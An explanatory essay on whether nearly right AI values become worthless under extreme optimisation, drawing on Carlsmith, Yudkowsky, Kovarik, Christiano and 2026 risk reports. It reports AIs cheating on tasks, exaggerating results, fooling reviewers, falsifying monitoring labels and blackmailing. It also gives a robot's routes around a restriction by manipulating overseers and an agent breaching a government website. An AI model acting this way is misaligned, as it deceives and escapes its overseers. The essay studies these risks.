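Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that, when everyday work is difficult to check, cheat on hard tasks and exaggerate what they have achieved. Their reports sometimes convince an AI reviewer that unfinished work is complete, and this has occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Anthropic has also published cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs.

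This counts against the picture of a nice but naive 12-year-old. It is also roughly what one would expect from systems whose developers reward work that looks finished, a familiar proxy failure that can occur without alien drives or hostility. The gap between good work and apparently good work matters for the thought experiment because it already appears in systems with limited abilities, on tasks where people are trying to close it.

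### From ordinary tests to unlimited optimisation

No experiment has given a model unlimited reach. Every test uses a situation that researchers can construct, a limited set of actions and someone to judge the result. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Vojta Kovarik, who co-wrote *Extinction Risks from AI*, said that current language models do care about people's preferences. He thought the important question was whether powerful models would care robustly. They would have to avoid also caring about other things, such as predicting text accurately, and their values would have to generalise correctly and survive a large increase in optimisation pressure.

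The experiments on emergent misalignment and blackmail are about generalisation. They are evidence against two simple views: that training affects only the cases it covers, and that teaching a model to behave well in one setting makes it good everywhere. They provide much less evidence about optimisation pressure, because the models were answering questions or acting out a scene, not searching millions of possible worlds for the one that scores highest by their own values.

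A low error rate on such tests is not enough either, as the spike proxy illustrated. A system can agree with people about almost every outcome and still give a perfect score to a universe of Armstrong's puppets. Grace's observation about computer-generated faces has the same limit because it concerns typical outputs.

Researchers could learn more by making the search stronger in stages. A model could use its own judgement to pick the best of ten plans, then of a thousand, then of a million. At each stage, people would rate whether the chosen plan was really better. If their ratings kept rising, this would be stronger evidence for the optimists than the model's good behaviour in conversation. If the ratings rose and then fell, as in the experiments on reward models, the turning point would show how much optimisation the learned values could withstand. The test would work only for plans that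 people could judge, and an unlimited optimiser would soon go beyond those.

The systems that people test may also differ from any that could become an unlimited optimiser. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models might not carry over once AIs modify themselves or design their successors, or if a new kind of algorithm replaces the present one. They direct this warning at people who are reassured by the friendliness of current models, but it applies equally to the cases they cite as evidence for their own view, in which models blackmailed people, cheated or encouraged delusions.

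## Whose standard decides what is valueless

The thought experiment is about what an optimised world would be worth by human standards, but people's standards differ. Yudkowsky thought that repeating one perfect experience forever, or replacing real achievements with pleasant illusions, would ruin the future. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith remarks that some of his friends would accept such futures. If they still would after careful reflection, their ideal world might be worth as little to Yudkowsky as a world of paperclips.

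### The same argument applied to people

Carlsmith's essay takes the reasoning that makes a nearly right AI seem dangerous and applies it to a human being with unlimited power:

1. Two people's values probably differ at least slightly, even after both have reflected.
2. One of them gains complete control and arranges the universe to score as high as possible by their own values.
3. Values that agree in ordinary cases come apart under extreme optimisation.
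4. The other person should therefore expect the result to be worth very little.

None of these steps depends on the optimiser being a machine. Humans resemble one another in their brains, bodies and upbringings, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to block the third step.

Explanations of why an AI's values might go wrong often apply to people too. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of competing parts, whose final goals depend on how each mind resolves its internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct goals. Human minds are also tangled, and reality doesn't correct their goals either.

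Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track through the middle of the network, so a passenger making a short trip there can take any of them. Further out, the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday matters, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

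Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that people should trust nobody but themselves with such power, and not even their future selves, whose values might change after they read a book or fell in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but anyone who agrees with him has to weaken one of the premises or explain why differences between humans do less damage than differences between humans and AIs.

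### Two people who almost agree

A total utilitarian wants the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as high as possible, and an average utilitarian wants the average to be as high as possible. This small difference doesn't affect any decision while the population stays fixed, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people. The two can disagree only when somebody can change how many people exist, as an unlimited optimiser can.

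In a hypothetical universe with a million units of resources, a person who receives r units has a wellbeing of 100 − 100/r, up to 100 units, beyond which extra resources make no difference. One unit gives a wellbeing of 0, which is a life that is neither good nor bad. Two units give 50, and 100 or more give 99.

| Units per person | People | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
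| 2 | 500,000 | 50 | 25 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 90 | 9 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 990,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 99 | 99 |

The total utilitarian's ideal is the world with half a million people. The average utilitarian would be equally satisfied with 10,000 people or one. If an optimiser served the average utilitarian and created a single person, the total utilitarian would get 0.0004% of the best possible value. If it served the total utilitarian, the average utilitarian would still get about half of the best possible value.

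Neither ideal world has to contain anyone alive today. Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to replace human bodies with whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

### Reflection and shared goals

The two utilitarians might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against counting on this. People's values may look similar today partly because few people have reflected on them much. More reflection could move them further apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

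Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put this kind of pressure on an unlimited optimiser.

Some people expect agreement because moral views have improved on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women. Forethought replies that much of this progress came from people who campaigned for themselves. Such campaigning can't help with the question that divides the two utilitarians, because people who do not exist can't campaign for themselves.

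Reflection would be most likely to settle the two utilitarians' disagreement if there were an objective moral truth for both to discover. Even then, Forethought thinks people might find the truth so alien that they would decline to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, the two may already agree on all the facts and reason without mistakes, so correcting errors would not resolve their disagreement.

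Even two total utilitarians could disagree about which possible experiences are best. Forethought compares reaching agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. But they may not need to agree exactly. If each thinks the other's favourite experience is 95% as good as their own, either could safely let the other fill the universe with it. The danger is that one of them might think the other's favourite has no value at all, for example because it involves no real consciousness.

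People who disagree about details may also share a more abstract goal. Suppose one person loves pizza and hates seafood, while another has the opposite tastes. Both could be happy in a world where everyone can find food they like, because each can have what they want without taking it from the other.

The two utilitarians also share an abstract goal, since both want people's lives to go well. But an optimiser has to choose how many people there will be and what resources they will have, and there the two disagree again. An abstract goal can make people's values compatible only if one arrangement of the world satisfies all those values.

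### Values that modest resources satisfy

A more promising reason to trust other people is that many human wants are easy to satisfy. Someone who has a comfortable home, good health and plenty of free time may gain little from owning a second galaxy. Forethought accepts that very rich people might therefore spend a growing share of their resources helping others, even if they cared about others only slightly.

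The average utilitarian in the example gains nothing from giving each person more than 100 units. If they cared even slightly about the total, they could choose 10,000 people instead of one without lowering the average. That would raise the total utilitarian's share from 0.0004% to about 4%. If the average utilitarian accepted an average of 90 instead of 99, the share would rise to 36%. The total utilitarian can always use more resources to increase the total, so a similar concession from them would always reduce it.

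But not all self-interested goals are modest. A person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, create endless blissful copies of themselves, or build more shrines than a rival. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence about how people who owned galaxies would behave, but it does not suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

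An optimiser whose goals can be satisfied with modest resources is therefore safer only if it also has some reason to use the remaining resources well. Carlsmith adds that if such goals make people safer optimisers, developers might be able to give AIs goals of the same kind. The protection would then come from how little the goals require, not from their being human.

### Hanson's complaint

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI are being unfair to AIs, which he sees as one kind of descendant, a complaint Carlsmith reconstructs in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). These people fear AIs more than they fear future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims. He expects AIs to think much like people, since they will have to fit into jobs and institutions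 that people designed, and he expects laws and incentives to restrain them as they restrain us.

Hanson also expects future humans to be less like us than we imagine. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks competition, technology and chance caused more of that change than rational argument did. If people can accept such changes in their human descendants, he sees no good reason not to accept them in AI descendants. Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) attributes people's greater resistance to AI descendants partly to prejudice against artificial minds and partly to fear of change.

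Hanson is also wary of what controlling future values would require. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he pointed out that somebody would have to stop every team in the world from creating descendants with unapproved values. He called this "value totalitarianism", but thought it deserved consideration as an option.

Carlsmith finds the first half of the complaint weak, because an AI could learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, and laws might not restrain AIs that held most of the real power. An unlimited optimiser is the extreme case of such an AI, since nobody can punish it.

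He takes the second half more seriously but thinks it may support the opposite conclusion. Suppose our descendants' values would drift until they created a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection. Anyone who cared about the future would then have a reason to influence it more.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not control later values. Carlsmith answers that almost any being would be glad of the process that gave it its values, even a being that wanted as much suffering as possible. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve if they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, then preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend the change in values this way, because he doubts that reasons had much to do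 with it.

The complaint is most convincing against an optimiser that locks in the opinions of whoever is alive when it takes control. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the same warning about societies that accepted slavery, and *The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes a similar argument about present-day values. But even if present-day people have no special right to decide the future, it doesn't follow that whatever an alien optimiser creates will be good.

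### Good neighbours with worthless hobbies

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith suggests that people already know how to live with others whose values they do not share. He imagines a group of humans who spend all their spare money on making paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and keep the paperclips in their own gardens and garages. Most people would find this hobby strange but not threatening.

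Suppose these people work so hard and well that they honestly acquire nearly all the resources in the universe. Everyone else keeps a safe and generous share, but they turn the remaining galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have, and he doubts it would justify the same violence in response.

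### Whether a world without humans could have value

In 2018, Christiano asked which AIs people could be content to leave the universe to, even if those AIs pursued their own aims instead of ours. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that does what people want is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

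Christiano rejected the idea that people should approve of whatever their AI descendants choose to do. The idea treats AIs like children, but he thought it equally reasonable to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe pursuing something that had once been profit. He also warned against confusing kindness towards an AI with approval of its plans, since a conscious AI may deserve decent treatment even if it would be a terrible ruler.

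However, he thought that some AIs with non-human goals would be good successors. His clearest example was a civilisation that evolved inside a detailed simulation of the Earth. He doubted that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller, would make its people's lives less valuable if its history was much like ours. He guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own aims would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, but he thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90%. He still preferred an aligned AI, because people could use it to keep their options open while they thought about the question.

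*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later post that quotes Christiano's essay, argues that much of the belief that such AIs would create nothing of value comes from the popular image of the paperclip maximiser. Its evidence is an informal Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of how common the belief is. But the point is fair, because an AI could differ greatly from humans without wanting something as dull as paperclips.

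In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) agrees that a good future need not contain humans. He would be delighted by strange artificial minds that enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he objects that this generosity is itself a human value. A person's goodwill toward an ant queen does not make her return it. An AI would be generous in this way only if something in its design or training made it so, and he doubts that AI development is on course to do that.

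Christiano accepted that such values do not arise automatically, but he objected to Soares's suggestion that AIs would have no concern for people at all. Humans care a little about the wishes of creatures much weaker than themselves. As Soares paraphrased the argument, because the one kind of mind we have observed cares in this way, we might start with an estimate of about 50% that another kind would too. Evidence that human kindness had unusual causes might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%. The argument gives some hope that an AI would spare existing people, but less hope for what it would do with other galaxies, since a very slight concern for people would hardly affect that.

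Soares also compares a universe without consciousness to an art gallery with nobody in it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had similarly imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious being left to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Such a society could be rich, complicated and busy, so these qualities alone don't show that a world without humans has value.

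If conscious experience is what matters, humans could disappear without the universe losing its value, as long as other conscious beings replaced them. The *Better Futures discussion thread*, however, describes a "humanity forever" view, on which even thoughtful and decent AI successors might leave the world empty of what people care about. On the opposite view, a great future has to be radically different from humanity. Carlsmith is unsure whether the concept of consciousness will survive closer study. He imagines aliens who deny that humans matter because human minds lack some feature that the aliens' minds have.

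### Near misses that are worse than nothing

A universe of paperclips has no value, but most people would not consider it worse than an empty one if it contains no suffering. A goal that refers to minds can lead to a world much worse than an empty one, because an optimiser may meet that goal by creating minds in terrible conditions.

Suppose an optimiser's goal is to have as many people as possible, and half a unit of resources is just enough to keep someone alive. The optimiser would create two million people, each with a wellbeing of −100 by the formula used earlier. Total wellbeing would be −200 million, compared with zero for a universe of paperclips. By the total utilitarian's standard, a machine that maximised only the number of people would therefore be far worse than one that maximised only paperclips. In ordinary life, by contrast, people who want more human beings and people who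 want more human happiness often support the same things, such as better medicine.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes two such "near misses". In one, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it unintentionally creates minds that suffer from depression or anxiety. In the other, a perfectly specified goal has its sign reversed, so the AI minimises human values instead of maximising them and actively searches for the worst possible world.

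Small mistakes sometimes reverse the meaning of a message. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer was asked about a fraudulent email and called it "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers then gained access to the campaign chairman's account, so the mistake did more harm than an unintelligible reply would have done.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, concluded that an AI's design should be far from any that could produce an outcome worse than death. He was concerned even about an AI that contained an exact description of human values, if its designers were not sure it would pursue them correctly. An AI that has never represented what people value cannot aim at the exact opposite.

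Reducing Suffering suggests that this kind of risk rises and then falls as people get better at giving AIs human values. It is close to zero if an AI's goal has nothing to do with people, and zero if the goal is perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, or whether current research is moving towards that peak or away from it.

An alien goal could still cause harm. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that pain may have evolved because it is an efficient way to control behaviour. A paperclip maximiser might therefore build workers that can suffer, and it would have no reason to spare them. A nearly right AI might at least avoid the worst agony. For this reason, Reducing Suffering does not claim that near misses are worse overall than completely alien goals.

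How much the risk matters also depends on whose values one uses. Suppose the universe would normally come to contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. For someone who wants only to reduce suffering, an AI with exactly that goal could at best remove that millionth, while a sign error, which would make the AI maximise suffering, would add the other 999,999 millionths. If the chance of a sign error were more than one in a million, building the AI would do more harm than good on average. A person who also valued happiness might accept a much larger risk, because success would be an enormous benefit by their values.

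According to Reducing Suffering, changes in human values are likely to be somewhat less dangerous than errors in an AI's values, because basic human instincts would probably prevent the worst outcomes. But those instincts have limits. The essay notes that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture for having the wrong religion, and a believer with unlimited power could put that belief into practice.

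## How the danger depends on what the system can reach

The results of a mistaken goal depend on which outcomes its holder can bring about, whether the holder is a person or a machine. For example, a believer who wants to see most of humanity tortured can do little about it with ordinary power.

Kovarik and colleagues call one claim about machines with no such limits Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". "Virtually any" allows exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down immediately or a perfect description of human values. The law is about extinction, which is easier to define than a worthless world but differs from it, as the first section explained.

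### Environments and what they stand for

A mathematical model contains no humans, so anyone who wants to test the law in one has to decide which of its states count as human extinction. In 2024 Kovarik proposed a definition with three parts:

1. The environment is the set of states that the model can be in.
2. The interpretation matches each of these states to a state of the real world. A state is extinction-level if it stands for a world in which every person on Earth is dead.
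3. A goal is a ranking of all the states. It is dangerous if every state above some point in the ranking is extinction-level.

The law holds in an environment if the set of dangerous goals is large. Kovarik did not settle how to measure "large".

In the mathematical model of chess, the states are positions on the board. If they stand for positions in a game between two friends, nobody dies in any of them, so no goal is dangerous. If the game stands for a war between two medieval kingdoms, many people die, but never everybody, so there are still no dangerous goals. A real superintelligence playing chess might find ways to affect the world beyond the board, but the model does not include such actions.

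A gridworld is a simple test environment in which an agent moves between squares. Suppose it has 25 squares, and stepping on one of them presses a button that wipes out humanity. If a goal is a ranking of the squares without ties, it is dangerous when the button square comes first, which is true of 4% of possible rankings. Designers can easily avoid these goals by giving the button square a low score.

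In any finite environment, the share of these rankings that are dangerous equals the share of states that are extinction-level. This suggests a quick argument for the law in the real world, though it works better for arbitrary goals than for the ones people would choose. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter contain no living people, so nearly all rankings put an arrangement without people first. But this counts every ranking equally, and a human-derived objective is far from random.

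The resource model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell seems more threatening, because in it an optimiser drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Kovarik pointed out that designers inside the model could solve the problem by telling the optimiser to make the smallest feature as large as possible, since it would then gain nothing by draining one feature to raise another. In the content recommendation example, this goal brings all four features to 5, the best possible state. When people value features unequally, the result is worse but still far from disastrous. If true utility is x + 2y, and x and y can add up to at most 5, this goal leads to 2.5 of each and a utility of 7.5 out of a possible 10.

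The repair works because the model includes a complete list of the features people care about, but nobody has such a list for the real world.

### Whether a simple model could contain the danger

Kovarik conjectured that, even if the law is true of the real world, it fails in every environment that is simple enough to analyse and at least somewhat accurate. To prove that goals lead to extinction in a model, researchers first have to specify which states represent extinction. They can then add an enormous penalty for those states to the goal.

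The accuracy condition excludes models built to produce the desired answer. In Kovarik's example, the states are infinite sequences of digits. One sequence, chosen at random, stands for utopia and all the others for extinction. Singling out the good sequence would take infinite effort, so the law holds, but the model is uninformative about AI because nobody tried to make it resemble the world.

If the conjecture is right, the lack of a rigorous model proving that AI could cause extinction is poor evidence of safety, though it is a common reason for doubting the danger. Kovarik is sympathetic to the demand for proof but thinks nobody could meet it here, whether or not the danger is real. The lack of a proof would not be evidence of danger either, and people who believe the law would have to rely on less rigorous arguments.

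Kovarik and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion by asking what an informative model would have to contain. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be wrong about many things and still help to settle the dispute, but a model with a stationary Moon cannot. By the same reasoning, a model that could test their argument for extinction would have to meet these conditions:

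- Concepts such as happiness and harm are not basic parts of the model. If the AI simply has one action called "help" and another called "harm", the difficulty of specifying human values has disappeared.
- The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way around restrictions, such as copying itself or influencing other agents.
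- Whoever built or chose the model was trying to represent reality.

Nobody can calculate the best strategy for pursuing a goal in the real world, which meets all five conditions. Researchers can do so in a toy model, but each condition makes the model harder to analyse. Experiments would avoid the mathematics, but they might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the law is true.

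In 2026, Cross and colleagues proved that catastrophic proxies exist even in very simple environments, which counts somewhat against the conjecture. However, the law requires nearly all goals to be dangerous, and the usual repair works in their railway example, where a large penalty for letting both trains turn would prevent the crash. In their continuous setting, correcting only the worst state is not enough, but a designer who could describe all the bad states could penalise them all.

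Marklund and colleagues' theorem is a more serious challenge to Kovarik's reasoning. In their model, a goal needs a minimum amount of information about human preferences, and a list of outcomes to avoid is part of that information. If the list is too long to fit in the goal, it cannot be added, even though the model is simple enough for a proof.

Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on how realistic the model is. Its largest estimates come from assuming that people's opinion of one outcome reveals almost nothing about their opinion of others, which makes the model a little like the random digits. A "catastrophe" in the model is an average result below a chosen threshold, and may not involve anyone's death. The theorem is good evidence that a model we can analyse may have no easy repair, but weak evidence that such a model could establish a law about extinction.

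Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. The theorems of 2026 are useful for studying one such part, what happens when a powerful agent pursues a flawed goal. They do not test whether a real agent could get around the barriers people put in its way.

### How much power is too much

The weak version of the law is that every wrong goal has some level of power at which pursuing it kills everyone, though that level may differ between goals. The stronger, uniform version is that there is a single level of power at which pursuing any wrong goal kills everyone. Logicians would say that the two versions differ in the order of their quantifiers.

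Similarly, every bridge would break under some load, but if engineers could keep building stronger bridges forever, no single load would break them all. If only the weak version is true, developers who kept improving an AI's goal might always stay ahead of its growing power. If the uniform version is true, then beyond some level of power no improvement would be enough, unless it produced a goal good enough to count as an exception.

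For a finite list of goals, the weak version implies the uniform one. If each goal becomes dangerous at some level of power, and more power never makes it safe again, then every goal on the list is dangerous at the highest of those levels. But that level might be far beyond anything a real system could reach, and neither version of the law is enough to determine whether a particular AI with a particular goal is dangerous.

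A quantitative version would describe how good the outcome is, given how good the goal is and how much power is used to pursue it. Kovarik wanted it to identify the point where more optimisation starts to make things worse, the point where people would have been better off with none, and the point where humanity dies out.

The spike proxy illustrates the first two of these points. It almost matches human values, which run from 0 to 1, but it gives its highest score to the worst state. The table assumes that the spike has straight sides and that all states are equally likely at the start.

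| Power | Expected human value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 470 | 0.995 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,500 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 |
| 2,110 | 0.50 |
| 3,100 | 0.01 |

Increasing the optimiser's power beyond about 470 is harmful, but the loss is hard to see at first. Someone who stopped the optimiser once value had fallen by a tenth would do so at a power of about 1,630, while people were still much better off than at the start. Whoever stopped it could then correct the goal and try again.

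This works only if power increases in small steps. If each new system were ten times as powerful as the last, a system with a power of 400 would produce an almost perfect world, and its successor, with a power of 4,000, would produce one worth almost nothing, without anyone having seen the decline in between.

People could therefore agree on the weak version of the law and still disagree about the risk from AI. The dangerous levels of power might be impossible to reach in practice, developers might choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation, or they might correct each goal in time.

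### The Omni Test

Under Yudkowsky's Omni Test (2016), an AI design is already faulty if it would do harm given unlimited knowledge and power, so applying the test doesn't require predicting how powerful the AI will become.

One reason for such a strict standard is that nobody can be very confident about how powerful an advanced AI could become, or how long people would have to react if its power grew. Yudkowsky did not want an AI's safety to depend on such guesses. He also thought that a failure in the extreme case usually exposes a more general mistake. For example, if an AI is searching for a way around its security measures, he would count that as a fault even if the search was certain to fail, because its designers should not have built something that looks for ways to hurt them.

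An AI can pass the test without using unlimited power well. It could suspend itself, or it could consider only the kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than every plan they have not forbidden. A sudden increase in power would then make many new plans possible, but the AI would not carry them out until people had approved them. The owner of the Outcome Pump instead had to forbid bad outcomes one at a time.

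Yudkowsky objected to designs that are safe only if a barrier holds, but he had no objection to barriers as a second line of defence. Even if an AI was designed not to seek new ways to communicate, he would still consider putting it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Yudkowsky's comparison with NASA engineers fixing a rocket's code makes the solution look easier than it is. Engineers usually know how to fix a program that crashes, but nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable AI that would be safe with unlimited power. Much everyday technology would also fail that test. A car with an infinitely powerful engine would be a disaster, but nobody considers this a flaw in ordinary cars. Defenders of the test can answer that a car does not try to get a bigger engine, whereas an AI might gain new abilities while pursuing its goal.

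If Carlsmith's version of the fragility argument is sound, few humans should be trusted with complete control of the universe either. People live safely alongside one another partly because no one has that much control.

### Safety that depends on limits

The opposing view is that a system that cannot do much harm is safe enough to use, whatever it would do with more power. Judgements about current AI systems already rely heavily on limits on what the systems can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the company's models is unlikely. Its case about misaligned models begins with the claim that they probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed.

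In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an expert opinion on the company's argument, not an independent test of the models.

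By Yudkowsky's standard, systems like these have a fault hidden by their lack of ability, or at least nobody has shown that they don't. For people deciding whether to use the systems today, that lack of ability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe. It will stop being a good reason when the systems improve, so anyone who relies on it needs to know what the systems can't do and how fast that is changing.

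Evaluators have found it increasingly difficult to find that limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find an upper bound by testing alone. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, a judgement that also drew on trends in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

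By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. These capabilities are especially important because an AI that speeds up AI research helps remove the limits on its successors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such research in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe at that time was low.

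Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that we have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over months.

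Developers can also limit what a system can reach, but how well such a barrier works depends on the abilities of the system behind it. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that seeks power but is useful for answering hard questions, such as how to cure cancer. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its plans, perhaps by promising to put them in charge of the Earth. It could build a second robot from its own spare parts, since the order does not mention other robots. It could damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the circle, or find a way to manipulate its overseer into withdrawing the order.

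However strong a barrier is, a more capable system is more likely to find its weak point. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of escaping, and a 10% chance of doing great harm if it escapes. The risk of great harm from an escape is then 0.1%. If the AI becomes capable enough to have a 50% chance of escaping, that risk rises to 5%, even though its goal has not changed.

### Barriers that failed in 2026

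In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that an Australian government minister released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

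The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site and found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, taken personal information or deleted anything.

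During one task, the same agent pursued the same goal at two institutions. Its attempt at one failed, while its attempt at the other became an international incident, because it could reach different things at each. OpenAI did not control the security of either institution. The assignment was ordinary, so checking it for dangerous aims would probably not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI also took a long time to discover the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not email the responsible Australian agency until 10 September, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response. Neth's suggestion that people stop a system when things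 start to get worse would have been little use here, because for weeks nobody knew anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. In four cases, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In Kovarik's terms, the testers had the wrong interpretation of their environment, because computers they thought were simulated were real. The models' task was to break into the computers, and doing so would have been harmless in the environment the testers thought they had built.

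Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of tests that had also been online. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The incidents are good evidence that a system's real reach can exceed what its developers assume, and that the developers may not notice for months. They are much weaker evidence about what the systems would do with unlimited power, since the agents went too far while pursuing limited tasks. A June progress report by METR (2026) found the same pattern more widely. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

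## Whether other agents would prevent the loss

An optimiser's reach depends on other agents as well as on barriers and its own abilities. In a multipolar future, several agents with different values share power, and none of them can push the whole universe to the extreme of its own goal. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on AI safety, suggests that such futures tend to be safer for humanity than ones in which a single system dominates. A safer future would not necessarily contain more of what people value.

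Carlsmith raised the question of whether other agents would prevent the loss in 2024, when he extended his definition of value fragility to cover many agents. In his scenario, each agent optimises intensely for its own values on reflection, and an onlooker with no power has values at least slightly different from all of theirs. Multipolar value fragility is the claim that the onlooker should by default expect the resulting future to be worth very little by its own values.

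Carlsmith considered two arguments that other agents would not prevent the loss. One is that the agents would merge. An agent that wants paperclips and another that wants staples can avoid conflict by agreeing to pursue a weighted sum of their goals. If all the agents did this, they would act like a single optimiser with a slightly wrong goal, and the original argument would apply. Carlsmith noted that predicting such mergers among real agents would require separate evidence.

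The other argument is that the agents would divide the universe among themselves, and each would optimise its own region as hard as a single ruler would. If a universe of paperclips is worthless to the onlooker, so is one divided into regions of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks.

Many people still feel that sharing power would help, but Carlsmith found it hard to say why. With more agents, there is a better chance that one of them has the onlooker's values, but an exact match is unlikely. Rivals might also stop each agent from increasing its share of what it wants from 90% to 99.9999%. Most of the harm may occur in that final increase, but Carlsmith could not think of a convincing example. He was more interested in the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with one another create something healthier than any would create alone, as in an ecosystem. However, he did not see why the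 onlooker would like the result.

Readers of his essay offered other reasons. One argued that today's world is pretty good and that the agents' values would be scattered around its values. Another pointed out that a completely selfish person already lives among billions of people who do not share their goals and could easily take everything they own, but laws and moral norms usually prevent this. The example shows that a huge imbalance of power need not be fatal. However, the selfish person also pays taxes, does useful work and has the same legal rights as everyone else, while AIs might get nothing comparable from people.

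### What a small share is worth

Unlike Carlsmith's onlooker, the selfish person keeps some resources. Suppose the universe contains 10<sup>20</sup> units of resources and an agent keeps 1% of them, or 10<sup>18</sup> units. If value is linear in resources, the agent gets 1% of the attainable value. If value is the logarithm of the number of units, so that a single unit is worth zero, the agent gets 18/20, or 90%.

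| Share kept | Value kept, if linear | Value kept, if logarithmic |
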